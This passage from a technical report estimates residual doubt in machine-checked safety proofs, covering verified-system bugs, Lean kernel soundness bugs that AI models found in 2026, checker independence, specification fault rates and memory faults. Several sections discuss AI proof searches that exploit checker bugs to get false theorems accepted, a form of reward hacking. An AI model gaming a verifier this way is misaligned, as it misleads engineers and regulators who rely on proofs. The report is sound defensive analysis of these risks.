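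A model of a processor can be wrong without anyone noticing. Monniaux and Boulmé describe a version of CompCert for a processor with a special load instruction, which returns 0 instead of stopping the program if the address is invalid. All the proofs went through with a model that counted an address as invalid if it was outside the program's own blocks of memory. But the processor checks only whole pages, so a read just past the end of a block could return whatever was there instead of 0.

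In other cases the model did not record that certain instructions overwrite a register. Apparently no program was compiled incorrectly, because the compiler kept nothing important in that register. But an optimisation that used the register could have been proved correct and still made the compiler produce broken programs.

Translation tools are another possible source of bugs. Cryspen uses a tool called hax to translate the Rust code into F*, a verification language, and its proofs apply to that translation. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents five examples of insecure code that compiles, passes its tests and goes through hax without a warning. They show that the translation can hide a flaw, but not how often it does, because Kobeissi wrote them for this purpose.

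### The counts by location

| Systems examined | Proof or proof-checking tools | Specification | Unverified code | Compiler, runtime or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three distributed systems (Fonseca and colleagues) | 3 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| CompCert (Monniaux and Boulmé) | none | a few, in models of processors | 2 in the front end, most of the rest in the last stage | none reported |
| libcrux and hpke-rs (Kobeissi) | 1 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
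| lean-zip (kirancodes.me) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The three rows with full counts add up to 31 bugs, of which 20 were in unverified code. Classifying some of the bugs required judgement. For example, Fonseca and colleagues put Verdi's stack overflow in the shim layer, while the table lists it under the runtime. The three bugs they found in proof-checking tools were in the supporting software. Two could make the tools accept incorrect programs, and the third only prevented verification.

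The numbers in the table are low partly because of where people looked. Fonseca and colleagues excluded operating systems, hardware and the core of the verifier from their study. The agent in the lean-zip experiment could hardly have found an error in a specification, because the experimenter had deleted the theorems to avoid hinting that the code was verified.

There is no agreed denominator for converting these bug counts into rates. The three distributed systems total about 108,000 lines, including proofs, which gives 0.15 bugs per thousand lines. If their interface code totaled 1,000 lines, the 11 shim bugs would give a rate more than seventy times as high. Neither rate measures how often a system fails in use.

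The agent in the lean-zip experiment counted 105.8 million runs without a fault in the verified code. The formula for failure-free tests can't be used to turn that count into a failure probability below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ at 95% confidence, because a fuzzer picks strange inputs rather than the ones users supply. The tools also looked for crashes and memory errors, so they would not have detected a decompressor that returned the wrong bytes, which is the failure the theorem rules out.

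Testers also choose their targets, and an audit that finds nothing is less likely to become a paper. Even for one auditor and one developer, the number of vulnerabilities reported depends on what the auditor includes. *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (Symbolic Software, March 2026) listed eleven, *The Verification Facade* (Symbolic Software, April 2026) listed sixteen across six projects, and the revised version of Kobeissi's paper lists thirteen in two libraries.

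Finally, the counts leave out bugs that nobody has found, and there is no good way to tell how many remain. The two specification errors in ML-KEM were in the first version of the file, in August 2024, and stayed there for eighteen months even though anyone could have read them.

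## Estimating the chance that a machine-checked proof is unsound

The calculation for the reactor's shutdown function put the doubt about the proof at 10⁻⁴, by far the smallest of its terms. None of the bugs in verified systems came from a kernel that accepted a false theorem, which seems to justify a low figure. In the summer of 2026, however, people working with AI models repeatedly found ways to make Lean's kernel accept a proof of any statement. Whether 10⁻⁴ is still defensible depends mostly on who or what wrote the proof.

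### Bugs, accidents and exploits

A soundness bug lets a proof checker accept a proof of a false statement. People usually demonstrate one with a proof of False, a statement that is false by definition and from which every other statement follows. An assessor could be interested in any of these probabilities:

- The bug probability is the chance that the checker contains some soundness bug.
- The accident probability is the chance that an honest proof relies on a bug by mistake.
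- The exploit probability is the chance that a search rewarded for acceptance finds a bug and uses it.

The Lean Language Reference counts a proof attempt as honest if it is meant to produce a valid proof, however many mistakes it contains, and gives separate, stricter advice for attempts that may be meant to mislead. An AI system's proofs can need the stricter treatment even if the system doesn't intend to deceive. If its training rewards every proof that the checker accepts, an exploit gets the same reward as a valid proof.

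Lean's bug probability in early July 2026 turned out to be 1, but its accident probability was still small. A repaired kernel lets us check this in retrospect, because it rejects any old proof that relied on the bug. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, contains more than 200,000 theorems and passes the repaired kernel of Lean 4.35.0 on the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests Lean proof checkers. By the formula for failure-free tests, no failures in 200,000 theorems means an accident probability of at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per theorem, at 95% confidence. This figure is rough because theorems are not independent trials, someone may have quietly rewritten a proof that stopped working, and the check cannot reveal reliance on undiscovered bugs. It also applies to only one theorem, so a proof that depends on 50 theorems could have fifty times the doubt, or 7.5 × 10⁻⁴.

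Mathlib's record provides almost no evidence about the exploit probability, because its contributors were not trying to break the kernel. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), soundness bugs are rare and generally occur in cases that are poorly tested because the developer never considered the error condition. Honest users seldom trigger these cases either, but a search for exploits can target them.

### The searches of 2026

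In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq with tips from experts. Such bugs had previously surfaced about once a year. That rate reflected how hard people had been looking, and the jump did not come from Rocq getting worse.

The model found no proof of False in Lean's official kernel. This turned out to be weak evidence that the kernel was sound, because Lean's developers fixed eight soundness bugs between 22 July and 21 August. According to the release notes in the Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, Patrick Hulin found the first bug with help from another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

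The second bug attracted the most attention. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean accepted. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after the report. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, later wrote a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

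The notes for *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* list three soundness bugs in addition to those two. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more, which OpenAI's internal models had found. The developers fixed these last three in *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* and described them again in *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*.

| Fixed in 2026 | Part at fault | Other defences |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Kernel: checks on one kind of definition | Comparator blocks it |
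| 28 July | Kernel: a complicated class of user-defined types | nanoda lacks the bug, but an older version accepted the Collatz disproof |
| 10 August | Kernel: levels of types | nanoda blocks it |
| 10 August | Kernel: names it generates internally | Comparator blocks it |
| 10 August | Module system | Comparator blocks it |
| 21 August | Kernel: stored results of comparisons | nanoda blocks it |
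| 21 August | Kernel: test for whether something is a proposition | nanoda accepted the bad proof; lean4lean probably lacks the bug |
| 21 August | Runtime: memory management | nanoda lacks the bug |

(Comparator is a tool that checks a proof against a trusted statement of the theorem. nanoda and lean4lean are alternative checkers.)

The three bugs from OpenAI require deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly to people who check proofs from untrusted sources rather than their own. A count of the kernel's lines understates how much code a checked proof relies on. Two of the eight bugs were outside the kernel, and Lean's developers began to require a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because faults in older versions could make Lean's results wrong.

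People have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, according to *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz episode. De Moura expects more in Lean. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, quotes him as saying, "This is going to keep happening." Brossard also points out that anyone who had used Lean to certify a product would need to check the proofs again with a repaired kernel. Rechecking is at least quick, since the official kernel checks all of Mathlib in about 34 minutes of computing time on the arena.

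### What an accepted proof is worth

An exploit probability is not yet a residual doubt, because a search with a true theorem to prove may well find a valid proof. Suppose that, before the search, the theorem has probability *t* of being true. If it is true, the search finds a valid proof with probability *h*. Whenever it has no valid proof, it finds an exploit with probability *e*. Bayes' theorem then gives

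*P*(theorem false | proof accepted) = (1 − *t*)*e* / [(1 − *t*)*e* + *t*(*h* + (1 − *h*)*e*)]

Suppose a well-tested shutdown function has a 90% chance of meeting its specification, and an AI system has an 80% chance of proving this if it is true. If *e* is 1%, an accepted proof leaves a doubt of about 1.4 × 10⁻³. Now suppose the same system is given a famous open problem, where the statement to be proved has a 1% chance of being true and the system has a one in a thousand chance of finding a valid proof if it is. With *e* still at 1%, an accepted proof is almost certainly bad, with a doubt of about 99%. A sensible mathematician would have had roughly this much doubt about the Collatz disproof.

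Users of SymCrypt can therefore do without trusting the AI agents that wrote its proofs only as long as *e* is small.

### Why two checkers are not twice as many nines

An obvious remedy is a second checker, such as nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. It uses its own code to check proofs exported from Lean. Suppose a search has a 1% chance of producing an invalid proof that the official kernel accepts, and a 1% chance of producing one that nanoda accepts. The chance of producing one that both accept would then be one in 10,000. As with redundant programs, this calculation assumes that the failures are independent, which the events of 2026 give good reason to doubt.

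The Collatz disproof passed both checkers through two unrelated bugs. nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but it had another, which its author had fixed about a week before the kernel's came to light. According to the postmortem, Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that models had simply become good enough to find such bugs. The notes for *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* advise anyone who must guard against malicious proofs to update both checkers.

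A month later, nanoda accepted a bad proof because the checker had the same fault as the official kernel. So two unrelated bugs can coincide if a search targets both, and one misunderstanding can produce the same bug in two checkers.

The right calculation multiplies the chance that the kernel accepts an unsound proof by the chance that nanoda accepts it, given that the kernel did. Lean's release notes describe how nanoda handled five of the eight bugs, and it accepted bad proofs in two of those cases. If the rate is 40%, the chance that both accept an unsound proof is 4 × 10⁻³, forty times the product of their separate chances. With only five cases, a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 5% to 85%. Even 5% gives 5 × 10⁻⁴, five times that product. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the Collatz disproof, so 40% may be too high for someone who updates promptly.

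In late November 2026 the arena ran 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs. Nine checkers accepted at least one, and one invalid proof got past six of them. If the nine had made their mistakes independently, we would expect about four cases of two checkers accepting the same invalid proof, but there were 29. Two pairs among the nine have matching names and probably share code. Leaving out one checker from each pair reduces the count to nine cases, against an expected 1.5. The test proofs target known weaknesses, so none of these numbers is a failure rate, but they show that the checkers' mistakes tend to fall on the same proofs.

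One reason is that the checkers have little to go on except each other. Breitner (2026), in *Lean Kernel Arena*, wrote that the specification for external checkers was unclear, and asked whether it was simply whatever the official kernel does. A programmer who resolves an unclear point by reading the kernel's code can copy its mistakes. Some checkers are copies in a stronger sense:

- lean4lean is a translation of the official kernel into Lean. *Lean4Lean* calls it an independent reimplementation, but Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation". The arena is closer to the truth, because the Collatz bug affected lean4lean too.
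- The developer of Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* started from nanoda's code, so its agreement with nanoda adds little.

Newly written checkers can also be unsound. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a checker written by an AI agent as "sound-by-construction" on what it accepts, but the checker accepts two of the invalid proofs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* shows that nanoda now rejects all 97. However, the tests are public and developers use them to repair their checkers, so a perfect score mainly rules out mistakes that people already know about.

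A second checker helps more against accidents. An honest proof that triggers a rare bug in the kernel is unlikely to also trigger an unrelated one in nanoda. That leaves only the bugs the two checkers share, so the 40% would be too high, because it includes proofs that use two separate bugs.

### Other ways to reduce the risk

Comparator addresses a cruder problem. A malicious Lean file can interfere with Lean itself through metaprograms, which run while Lean processes the file. Comparator therefore builds the proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data. It then replays the proof outside the sandbox with one or more checkers and confirms that the theorem matches a statement the user wrote in advance. The Lean Language Reference recommends Comparator, with external checkers switched on, for high-risk cases such as prize competitions and unaligned AI. Comparator would have blocked three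 of the eight bugs.

Comparator can't check whether the trusted statement expresses the intended problem. Reservoir, Lean's package index, gives the example of a challenge to settle a conjecture by filling in an equivalent statement. A solver can fill in the conjecture itself, which makes the equivalence trivial to prove.

Another approach is to verify the checker. Candle, which Kumar helped to develop, is a version of the proof assistant HOL Light with a machine-checked proof, down to the machine code, that it accepts only theorems that follow in its logic. Some trust is still needed, because another proof assistant, HOL4, checked that proof, and no consistent logic of this strength can prove its own consistency. But a search that attacks Candle can succeed only if there is a flaw in that proof, which people wrote honestly before the search began, or in the underlying hardware or assumptions.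 This replaces much of the exploit probability with a much smaller accident probability.

Lean has no complete equivalent yet. Parts of the lean4lean checker have been proved correct, and it rejects all 97 invalid proofs on the arena. It also rejects seven valid ones, including a large proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Rejecting a valid proof is safe in itself, but an assessor who gets used to false alarms may dismiss a correct rejection.

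Simplifying the kernel can also reduce the risk. HOL Light's kernel is tiny, whereas Lean's includes elaborate rules for user-defined types, and the Collatz bug was in those rules. Breitner's lean-inductive-models translates such types into simpler ones and checks the result. It caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from one of the August bugs, and on the arena it takes only about 7% longer than the official kernel to check Mathlib. However, a smaller kernel would not have prevented the memory fault in Lean's runtime.

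### Verifiers that trust a solver

All of this assumes that a tool produces a proof that another tool can check, but many program verifiers don't produce one. Dafny, the verifier used for the distributed system IronFleet, turns a program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to an automated solver called Z3. If Z3 reports that a formula has no counterexample, Dafny normally accepts the answer without a proof. F*, the language used for the libcrux proofs, works in much the same way.

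In Dafny, the solver is part of the trusted base, and it is far larger than a proof assistant's kernel because it contains the search methods that a proof assistant keeps outside the kernel. Fuzzing has found dozens of wrong answers in leading solvers. This most increases the chance that an honest user accidentally verifies something false, because every routine step in Dafny depends on the solver being right, whereas ordinary work in Lean rarely reaches the buggy parts of the kernel. Dafny also has no stored proof to recheck, so after a solver bug is fixed, the user has to run the whole verification again.

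A solver can also return a certificate that a simpler program checks. Lean's bv_decide tactic does this for problems about fixed-length binary numbers, using a certificate checker that has been proved correct in Lean. The checker has to be compiled to run fast enough, which adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base.

### A bet on expert review

People may still notice a flawed proof that the checkers accept. In September 2026, a formal-methods researcher with a background in cybersecurity and a programmer who writes metaprograms for Mathlib bet $256 on whether they would. The researcher wins if, within a year, someone posts an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers who examine and discuss it take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. The flaw can come from a bug in Lean or from a subtly wrong statement of the theorem.

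The researcher argues that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to train models on theorem proving, that such training consistently produces models that cheat, and that the cheating will become harder to spot as models improve. The researcher also considers it unclear whether OpenAI's models found all their bugs because someone asked them to, or found some while trying to earn rewards in training. Experience in security is another reason for humility, because attackers have exploited things as remote from software as the physics of memory chips.

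The programmer agrees that more bugs will turn up and that models will exploit them, but thinks experts will catch the result in time. Comparator forces an exploit into a plain data file, which reviewers can examine in many ways without running the attacker's code. A bad proof that one tool accepts tends to look odd in another. For example, when someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. The programmer worries most about a small exploit buried in an enormous proof and about a wrong statement on the trusted side.

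The programmer's argument is less reassuring for safety cases than for famous mathematics. In the Collatz episode, three days passed between publication and the bug report, but reviewers who looked at the proof could see that it relied on a trick, and nearly everyone would have suspected a disproof of that conjecture anyway. An unsound proof that a program meets its specification is harder for reviewers to catch, because the theorem is plausible and nobody has much reason to look.

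Neither bettor published a probability. If they had, it would have been the chance of at least one such event in a year among all the proofs people post, which could be high even if the chance for any particular proof is tiny.

### Choosing a figure

An assessor can arrive at a number for a particular proof as follows.

1. Run the proof again with current versions of the checkers, and list the axioms, solvers and compiled code it relies on.
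2. Decide whether the author could have gained from an invalid proof. If people or closely supervised tools wrote it, use the accident probability. If it came from a system trained or selected for acceptance, use the exploit probability.
3. For an honest proof, start from the Mathlib count. For 50 theorems this gives an upper limit of 7.5 × 10⁻⁴. Going down to 10⁻⁴ requires a judgement that bugs almost never affect ordinary proofs. The deliberate input that the known exploits needed makes this reasonable, and acceptance by nanoda makes it more so.
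4. For a rewarded search, measure *e* by giving a model of the same ability the same budget and asking it to prove False. If 300 independent attempts all fail, *e* is below about 1% at 95% confidence. Then use the formula for an accepted proof, with an honest estimate of how likely the theorem was before the search.
5. If a second checker also accepts the proof, multiply *e* by the chance that it would miss what the first one missed. On the 2026 record that is about 0.4 for nanoda.

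For the shutdown function, a proof written in good faith keeps the original doubt of 10⁻⁴ and the total of 0.0151. A proof from a rewarded search with *e* at 1% has a doubt of 1.4 × 10⁻³, or about 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ if nanoda accepts it too. With only the official kernel, the total rises to 0.0164, and the specification, at 10⁻², is still the largest source of doubt. The proof would overtake it if *e* exceeded about 7%. An *e* that high would not have been far-fetched for someone using Lean in early July 2026 to check the output of a model that could find these bugs.

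The estimate of *e* goes out of date quickly. A failed search by March's best model would have justified little confidence in August, so the assessor should repeat the search whenever a much stronger model appears. The assessor should raise *e* if someone finds an exploit that passes the current versions of both checkers, if the model is known to have cheated in training, or if the proof is huge and full of unusual metaprograms. The assessor should lower *e* if newer models search for months without finding an exploit, or if a verified checker accepts the proof. If the researcher wins the bet through a bug in Lean, *e* should rise, but if the researcher wins because the theorem was misstated, the doubt about specifications should rise instead.

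## Estimating how often requirements and specifications are wrong

The largest doubt about the reactor's shutdown function concerned its specification, at 10⁻². A specification can misstate the requirements, which are what people need the system to do in the world, or it can state them accurately when the requirements themselves leave something out. To estimate the chance of either error, an assessor has to look at how often other people's specifications turned out to be wrong.

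### Studies that start from failures

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined 387 errors that engineers found while testing the software of the Voyager and Galileo space probes. Of these, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo could have had significant or catastrophic effects. Lutz traced these safety-related errors from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and to the weakness in the development process that made the mistake likely. Most stemmed from problems with requirements or interfaces. Nearly half of the failures to recognise a requirement involved one that nobody had identified. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between programmers and systems engineers.

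Lutz found that faults in conditions and limits, which were nearly always wrong values, had a 73% chance of being safety-related. This figure is relevant to shutdown functions because they compare readings with limits.

Testers caught those errors before they could do harm. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, looked at what testing misses. They studied 189 highly critical anomalies, or unexpected behaviors reported by operators, from seven spacecraft in flight. Forty-four of the anomalies led to changes in the flight software. Eleven of those changes added a new requirement, and none corrected an old one. Seven of the new requirements dealt with rare events, such as a cloud of debris that kept a spacecraft from working out its position, and four made up for faulty or limited hardware. Lutz and Mikulski found it hard to see how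 a better process could have caught these cases before launch.

Lutz and Mikulski's later paper, *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, uses a broader definition that includes misunderstandings of existing requirements. It attributes 25 of the same 189 anomalies to requirements, along with 65 of 326 reports from testing the Mars Exploration Rovers.

Industrial control systems show a similar pattern. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 incidents by primary cause. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* attributes 44% (15 incidents) to inadequate specification, 20% to changes after commissioning, 15% to design and implementation, 15% to operation and maintenance, and 6% to installation and commissioning. The sample is small and old, since HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeats the analysis from its 1995 edition.

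Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, nine in ten of them in aerospace. Two NASA teams spent two years collecting every documented case they could find in which software behaved unexpectedly and could, in hindsight, have been written differently. Extra code would have prevented 40% of the incidents. The teams judged that nobody could reasonably have foreseen 16%. They classed another 16% as ordinary programming errors, such as the overflow that destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket, and none of the incidents came from a compiler or an operating system.

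Missing code does not always mean that the requirements were badly written. In 2007 the F-22 fighter's software failed at the International Date Line. Prokop thinks that requirements are in practice rarely detailed enough to mention something like the date line, and suggests that a realistic test might have been a better way to find the error.

### Why a share of failures is not a rate

All these studies start from known problems and measure what share involved requirements, but an assessor needs the chance that one particular specification is wrong. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 systems in one industry fail, 4 of them because of their specifications. In another industry, 50 of 100 systems fail, 20 of them because of their specifications. Specifications cause 40% of the failures in both industries, but the chance that a system fails because of its specification is 0.4% in the first and 20% in the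 second.

The share can rise as systems improve. If proofs had prevented the nine ordinary programming errors in Prokop's collection, missing code would have accounted for up to 22 of the remaining 46 incidents, or 48%, even though the specifications would have been no worse.

How investigators choose and classify cases also affects the share. HSE picked its cases to show that people could have prevented obvious defects. For each incident, Prokop's teams asked whether extra code would have prevented it, which is much easier to answer after an accident than before.

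The spacecraft data give a rough rate of 1.6 missing requirements per spacecraft (eleven across seven). If such omissions occur at random, a spacecraft has a 79% chance of at least one. Verified software doesn't look much better. According to *DafnyCert* (2026), a tool called IronSpec found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, and each bug let an incorrect program pass verification. These rates are for whole systems, though, and a shutdown function is a small part of one.

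### Faults per specification

The cryptographic library HACL* has been in use for nine years, and Bhargavan reports that its developers twice found bugs in the high-level specifications and had to change the code and proofs as well. HACL* has 245,000 lines of verified source, so this is 0.8 specification bugs per 100,000 lines. That rate is misleadingly low because the bugs were in the specifications, which are far shorter than the code and proofs. If the library had 20 separate specifications, two bugs would be one for every ten specifications. Two bugs are also too few to estimate a rate precisely, since a 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 0.24 to 7.2. Cryptography is a favourable case because published standards already define what each algorithm must do.

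Benchmarks for AI systems that write verified programs provide larger samples. One of them, VERINA, pairs 189 short programming problems in English with Lean specifications that people wrote or checked. Feng, Kafle and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, found faults in 16 of these specifications and in 18 of the 161 entries in CLEVER, a similar benchmark. One of the CLEVER faults was in a program rather than a specification, which leaves 33 faulty specifications out of 350, or 9.4%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 13%.

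Twenty-eight of the 33 specifications were too weak, meaning they allowed wrong outputs as well as right ones. The other five were wrong or possibly wrong. A program that meets a weak specification may still be right, but one that provably meets a wrong specification must be wrong somewhere.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, examined formal statements of mathematical problems. Their automatic checkers went through 10,318 entries in 13 versions of five benchmarks and certified 398 defects, such as theorems with counterexamples. That is 3.9 defects per 100 entries, but they warn against treating the counts as error rates because many of the versions overlap. Half of the defects were axioms in a single benchmark, where an AI system could "prove" a statement by citing it.

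FormalMath, the largest of the benchmarks, had no such axioms. The checkers certified 141 defects in its 5,560 statements, so at most 2.5% of the statements had a defect of this kind. The full error rate is probably higher, because the checkers cannot detect a statement that is provable but means the wrong thing.

A correct theorem can also be narrower than its label suggests. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) audited ten projects in a campaign to verify faster methods of multiplying integers. Two of the five projects with the status "Proved" had established only special cases.

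### Specifications written by AI

Feng and colleagues also had an AI system write specifications for 188 of the VERINA problems. They used a theorem prover to check whether each was equivalent to the human version, and inspected by hand those the prover could not settle. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports a similar comparison for 110 Dafny programs.

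| Specifications | Number examined | Faulty or different | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA, written by people | 189 | 16 | 8.5% |
| CLEVER, written by people | 161 | 17 | 10.6% |
| VERINA problems, written by AI | 188 | 5 | 2.7% |
| Dafny programs, written by AI | 110 | 4 | 3.6% |

The table does not show that AI writes better specifications than people. The AI system's work on VERINA had already passed an AI reviewer and the same automatic tests that found most of the faults in the human specifications. Any error the AI system shared with the human author would also have counted as agreement.

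AI systems write much worse specifications when the program they are given is faulty. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that only about a quarter of incorrect programs received a specification that was both valid and consistent with the requirements. When an incorrect program passed verification, it was usually because the program had misled the model rather than because the specification was merely too weak. Whoever writes the specification for the shutdown function, human or AI, should therefore work from the plant's requirements without seeing the code.

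### Ways to find the errors

One way to check a specification is to prove consequences that a correct one should have. For the shutdown function, engineers could prove that a rise in pressure never cancels a shutdown order, or that at least one program can satisfy the whole specification. The second proof would rule out contradictions, which are easy to introduce. An early version of one problem in the benchmark CombiBench assumed that a sequence had no period shorter than *N*, but zero counted as a period under its definition. The assumptions could never hold, so any conclusion followed from them.

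In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) used this idea in reverse. They reviewed 2,705 specifications by hand, then had AI agents try to prove that some were impossible to satisfy or conflicted with each other. These attempts, along with attempts to prove the reference programs wrong, exposed several errors that the reviewers had missed. They acknowledge that such proofs cannot show that a specification is complete or means what it should.

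Engineers can also test a specification directly by checking that it accepts an input paired with its correct output and rejects the same input paired with a slightly altered output. In VERINA, Feng and colleagues found 13 of the 16 known faults this way in nine minutes of computing. In the AI-written specifications, the method caught only two of the seven errors that the AI reviewer had missed. Three of the remaining specifications imposed a restriction that every test case happened to satisfy. The AI system had written those test cases itself, so someone other than the specification's author should supply the tests.

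*MutDafny* (2025) describes a tool that instead makes small changes to the program. If a change introduces a bug and the proof still succeeds, the specification is too weak at that point. The seven-line change that disabled IronFleet's exactly-once feature was a manual version of this test.

A second specification, written independently, can reveal errors that nobody thought to test for. Engineers then try to prove that the two specifications are equivalent and investigate any difference. On VERINA this took about eight hours and helped raise the number of known faults from 13 to 16. Comparing them cannot reveal an error that both writers make. Because so many of the incidents involved missing code, Prokop argues that independent versions should start from different requirements. For the reactor, one team could work from the regulator's requirements and another from an analysis of possible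 accidents.

Mathematicians sometimes already have a trusted second specification to check against, but no library contains a trusted definition of safe shutdown for a particular reactor. When Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean in November 2026, reviewers confirmed that its statement matched the definition in Lean's mathematics library.

Animation means running the specification so that operators can see what it would have the system do before anyone writes the program. Running libcrux's ML-KEM specification on a single value could have exposed its rounding error. Animation can also reveal requirements that are correct but surprising. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) describes 463 test reports from the Mars rovers, including 26 in which the software was right and the tester had misunderstood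 it in a way that could happen again in operation. For example, one tester expected a switched-off unit to reject commands, but it carried them out when it restarted. However, people run the scenarios they can think of, and the requirements missing from the seven spacecraft mostly concerned events that nobody had imagined.

AI reviewers are useful for screening, but an assessor should not rely on their approval alone. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 92 problems, it found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. Newer models can make the opposite mistake and approve bad statements. In a test cited by Mickus and Petkevičius, 17.9% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's approvals were of weakened statements. GPT-6 Sol never approved a bad statement in that test, but it recognised only 52.4% of the good ones.

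### A range for the shutdown function

These figures allow a rough estimate of the doubt about the shutdown function's specification:

doubt ≈ *r* × *k* × *s* + *m*

Here *r* is the fault rate for a specification the size of those in the benchmarks, *k* is the number of pieces of that size in the shutdown specification, *s* is the share of faults that survive the checks, and *m* is the chance that the requirements omit something.

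| | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault rate per piece, *r* | 7% | 9.4% | 13% |
| Number of pieces, *k* | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Share surviving checks, *s* | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Missing requirement, *m* | 0.2% | 1.6% | 5% |
| Doubt about the specification | 1.0% | 4.4% | 32% |

The values of *r* are the combined rate for VERINA and CLEVER, together with the lower and upper ends of its interval. Reactor engineers have more at stake than the people who wrote those benchmarks, but the benchmark problems are easier to state. The three pieces cover pressure, temperature and failed sensors, and the unfavourable case adds three more for matters such as timing and maintenance.

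The middle value of *s* assumes that testing misses a fifth of the faults, roughly as it did on VERINA, and that comparison with a second specification misses half of the faults that testing missed. The half is a guess, because nobody can count the errors that both writers share. The favourable case assumes that the comparison also misses only a fifth. The unfavourable case assumes that testing misses 70%, as it did with the AI-written specifications.

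The middle value of *m* divides the 11 missing requirements by the total number of functions on seven spacecraft, assuming 100 functions each. Novelty matters most in choosing between the values. The favourable value would suit a copy of a shutdown function that has been in use for decades, and the unfavourable value would suit a new type of reactor.

The original figure of 10⁻² therefore holds only if almost all the values are favourable. Using the middle estimate instead raises the bound on the probability that the safety claim is false from 0.0151 to about 0.049.

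An assessor can lower the middle estimate by allowing for correct programs whose specifications are too weak. In the benchmarks, 1.4% of the specifications were wrong or possibly wrong and 8% were too weak. If tests justify 90% confidence that the program behaves correctly wherever a weak specification leaves a gap, the doubt from misstated requirements falls from 2.8% to 0.7%, and the total falls to 2.3%. The 1.6% for missing requirements stays, because a program is unlikely to handle an event that its developers never considered. Missing requirements now make up about 70% of the doubt, so the engineers would gain more from looking for accidents they have overlooked than from rechecking the specification's wording.

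## Estimating the chance that the environment model is wrong

The calculation for the shutdown function put the doubt about its environment model at 5 × 10⁻³, a figure not yet supported by evidence. The model combines very different assumptions. One is that memory keeps what the program stores in it, and operators of large computer fleets have measured how often that fails. Another is that pressure never rises faster than a certain rate, which engineers can check while the plant runs. The proof also depends on assumptions that nobody has thought of, and these are the hardest to quantify.

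### Random hardware faults

Some hardware will probably fail over 40 years, so the assumption that it always works is almost certainly false. Including this in the residual doubt would push the doubt towards 1 and hide the other sources of doubt. It makes more sense to restrict the safety claim to times when the hardware works and account for hardware failures in the probability of failure on demand (pfd).

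*Corrigendum to: A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field* (Beigi, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports 72 faults per billion hours for each memory chip from one manufacturer and 96 for each chip from another. About 77% of the faults affect a single bit, and basic error correction can repair these. The faults it cannot repair occur 17 and 23 times per billion hours, respectively.

A fault affects the pfd only if it is present when a demand arrives. If it appears at a random moment between two tests, it stays hidden for half the interval on average. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* accordingly uses

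pfd ≈ *λT*/2,

where *λ* is the rate of dangerous faults and *T* is the time between tests. Suppose the shutdown computer has one memory module with 18 chips from the second manufacturer. Its rate of uncorrectable faults is then 18 × 22.94, or about 413 per billion hours.

| Time between tests | Contribution to the pfd |
|---|---|
| One year | 1.8 × 10⁻³ |
| One month | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One week | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

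Only weekly testing keeps this contribution below the regulator's limit of 10⁻⁴, but testing more often does not help with a fault in the program. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* treats a program's pfd as constant from one demand to the next, whereas the hardware figure is an average over the time the equipment spends out of order.

Chipkill, a stronger form of error correction, can repair the failure of a whole chip. Beigi and colleagues give chipkill's rate of uncorrectable faults as zero, but they count only faults within a single chip. *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays* (Boixaderas, Bartolome and colleagues, 2024) reports 71 uncorrected errors in 25 months among the roughly 25,000 memory modules of MareNostrum 3, a supercomputer that used a form of chipkill. That is about 150 per billion module-hours, so an assessor should not set the rate to zero.

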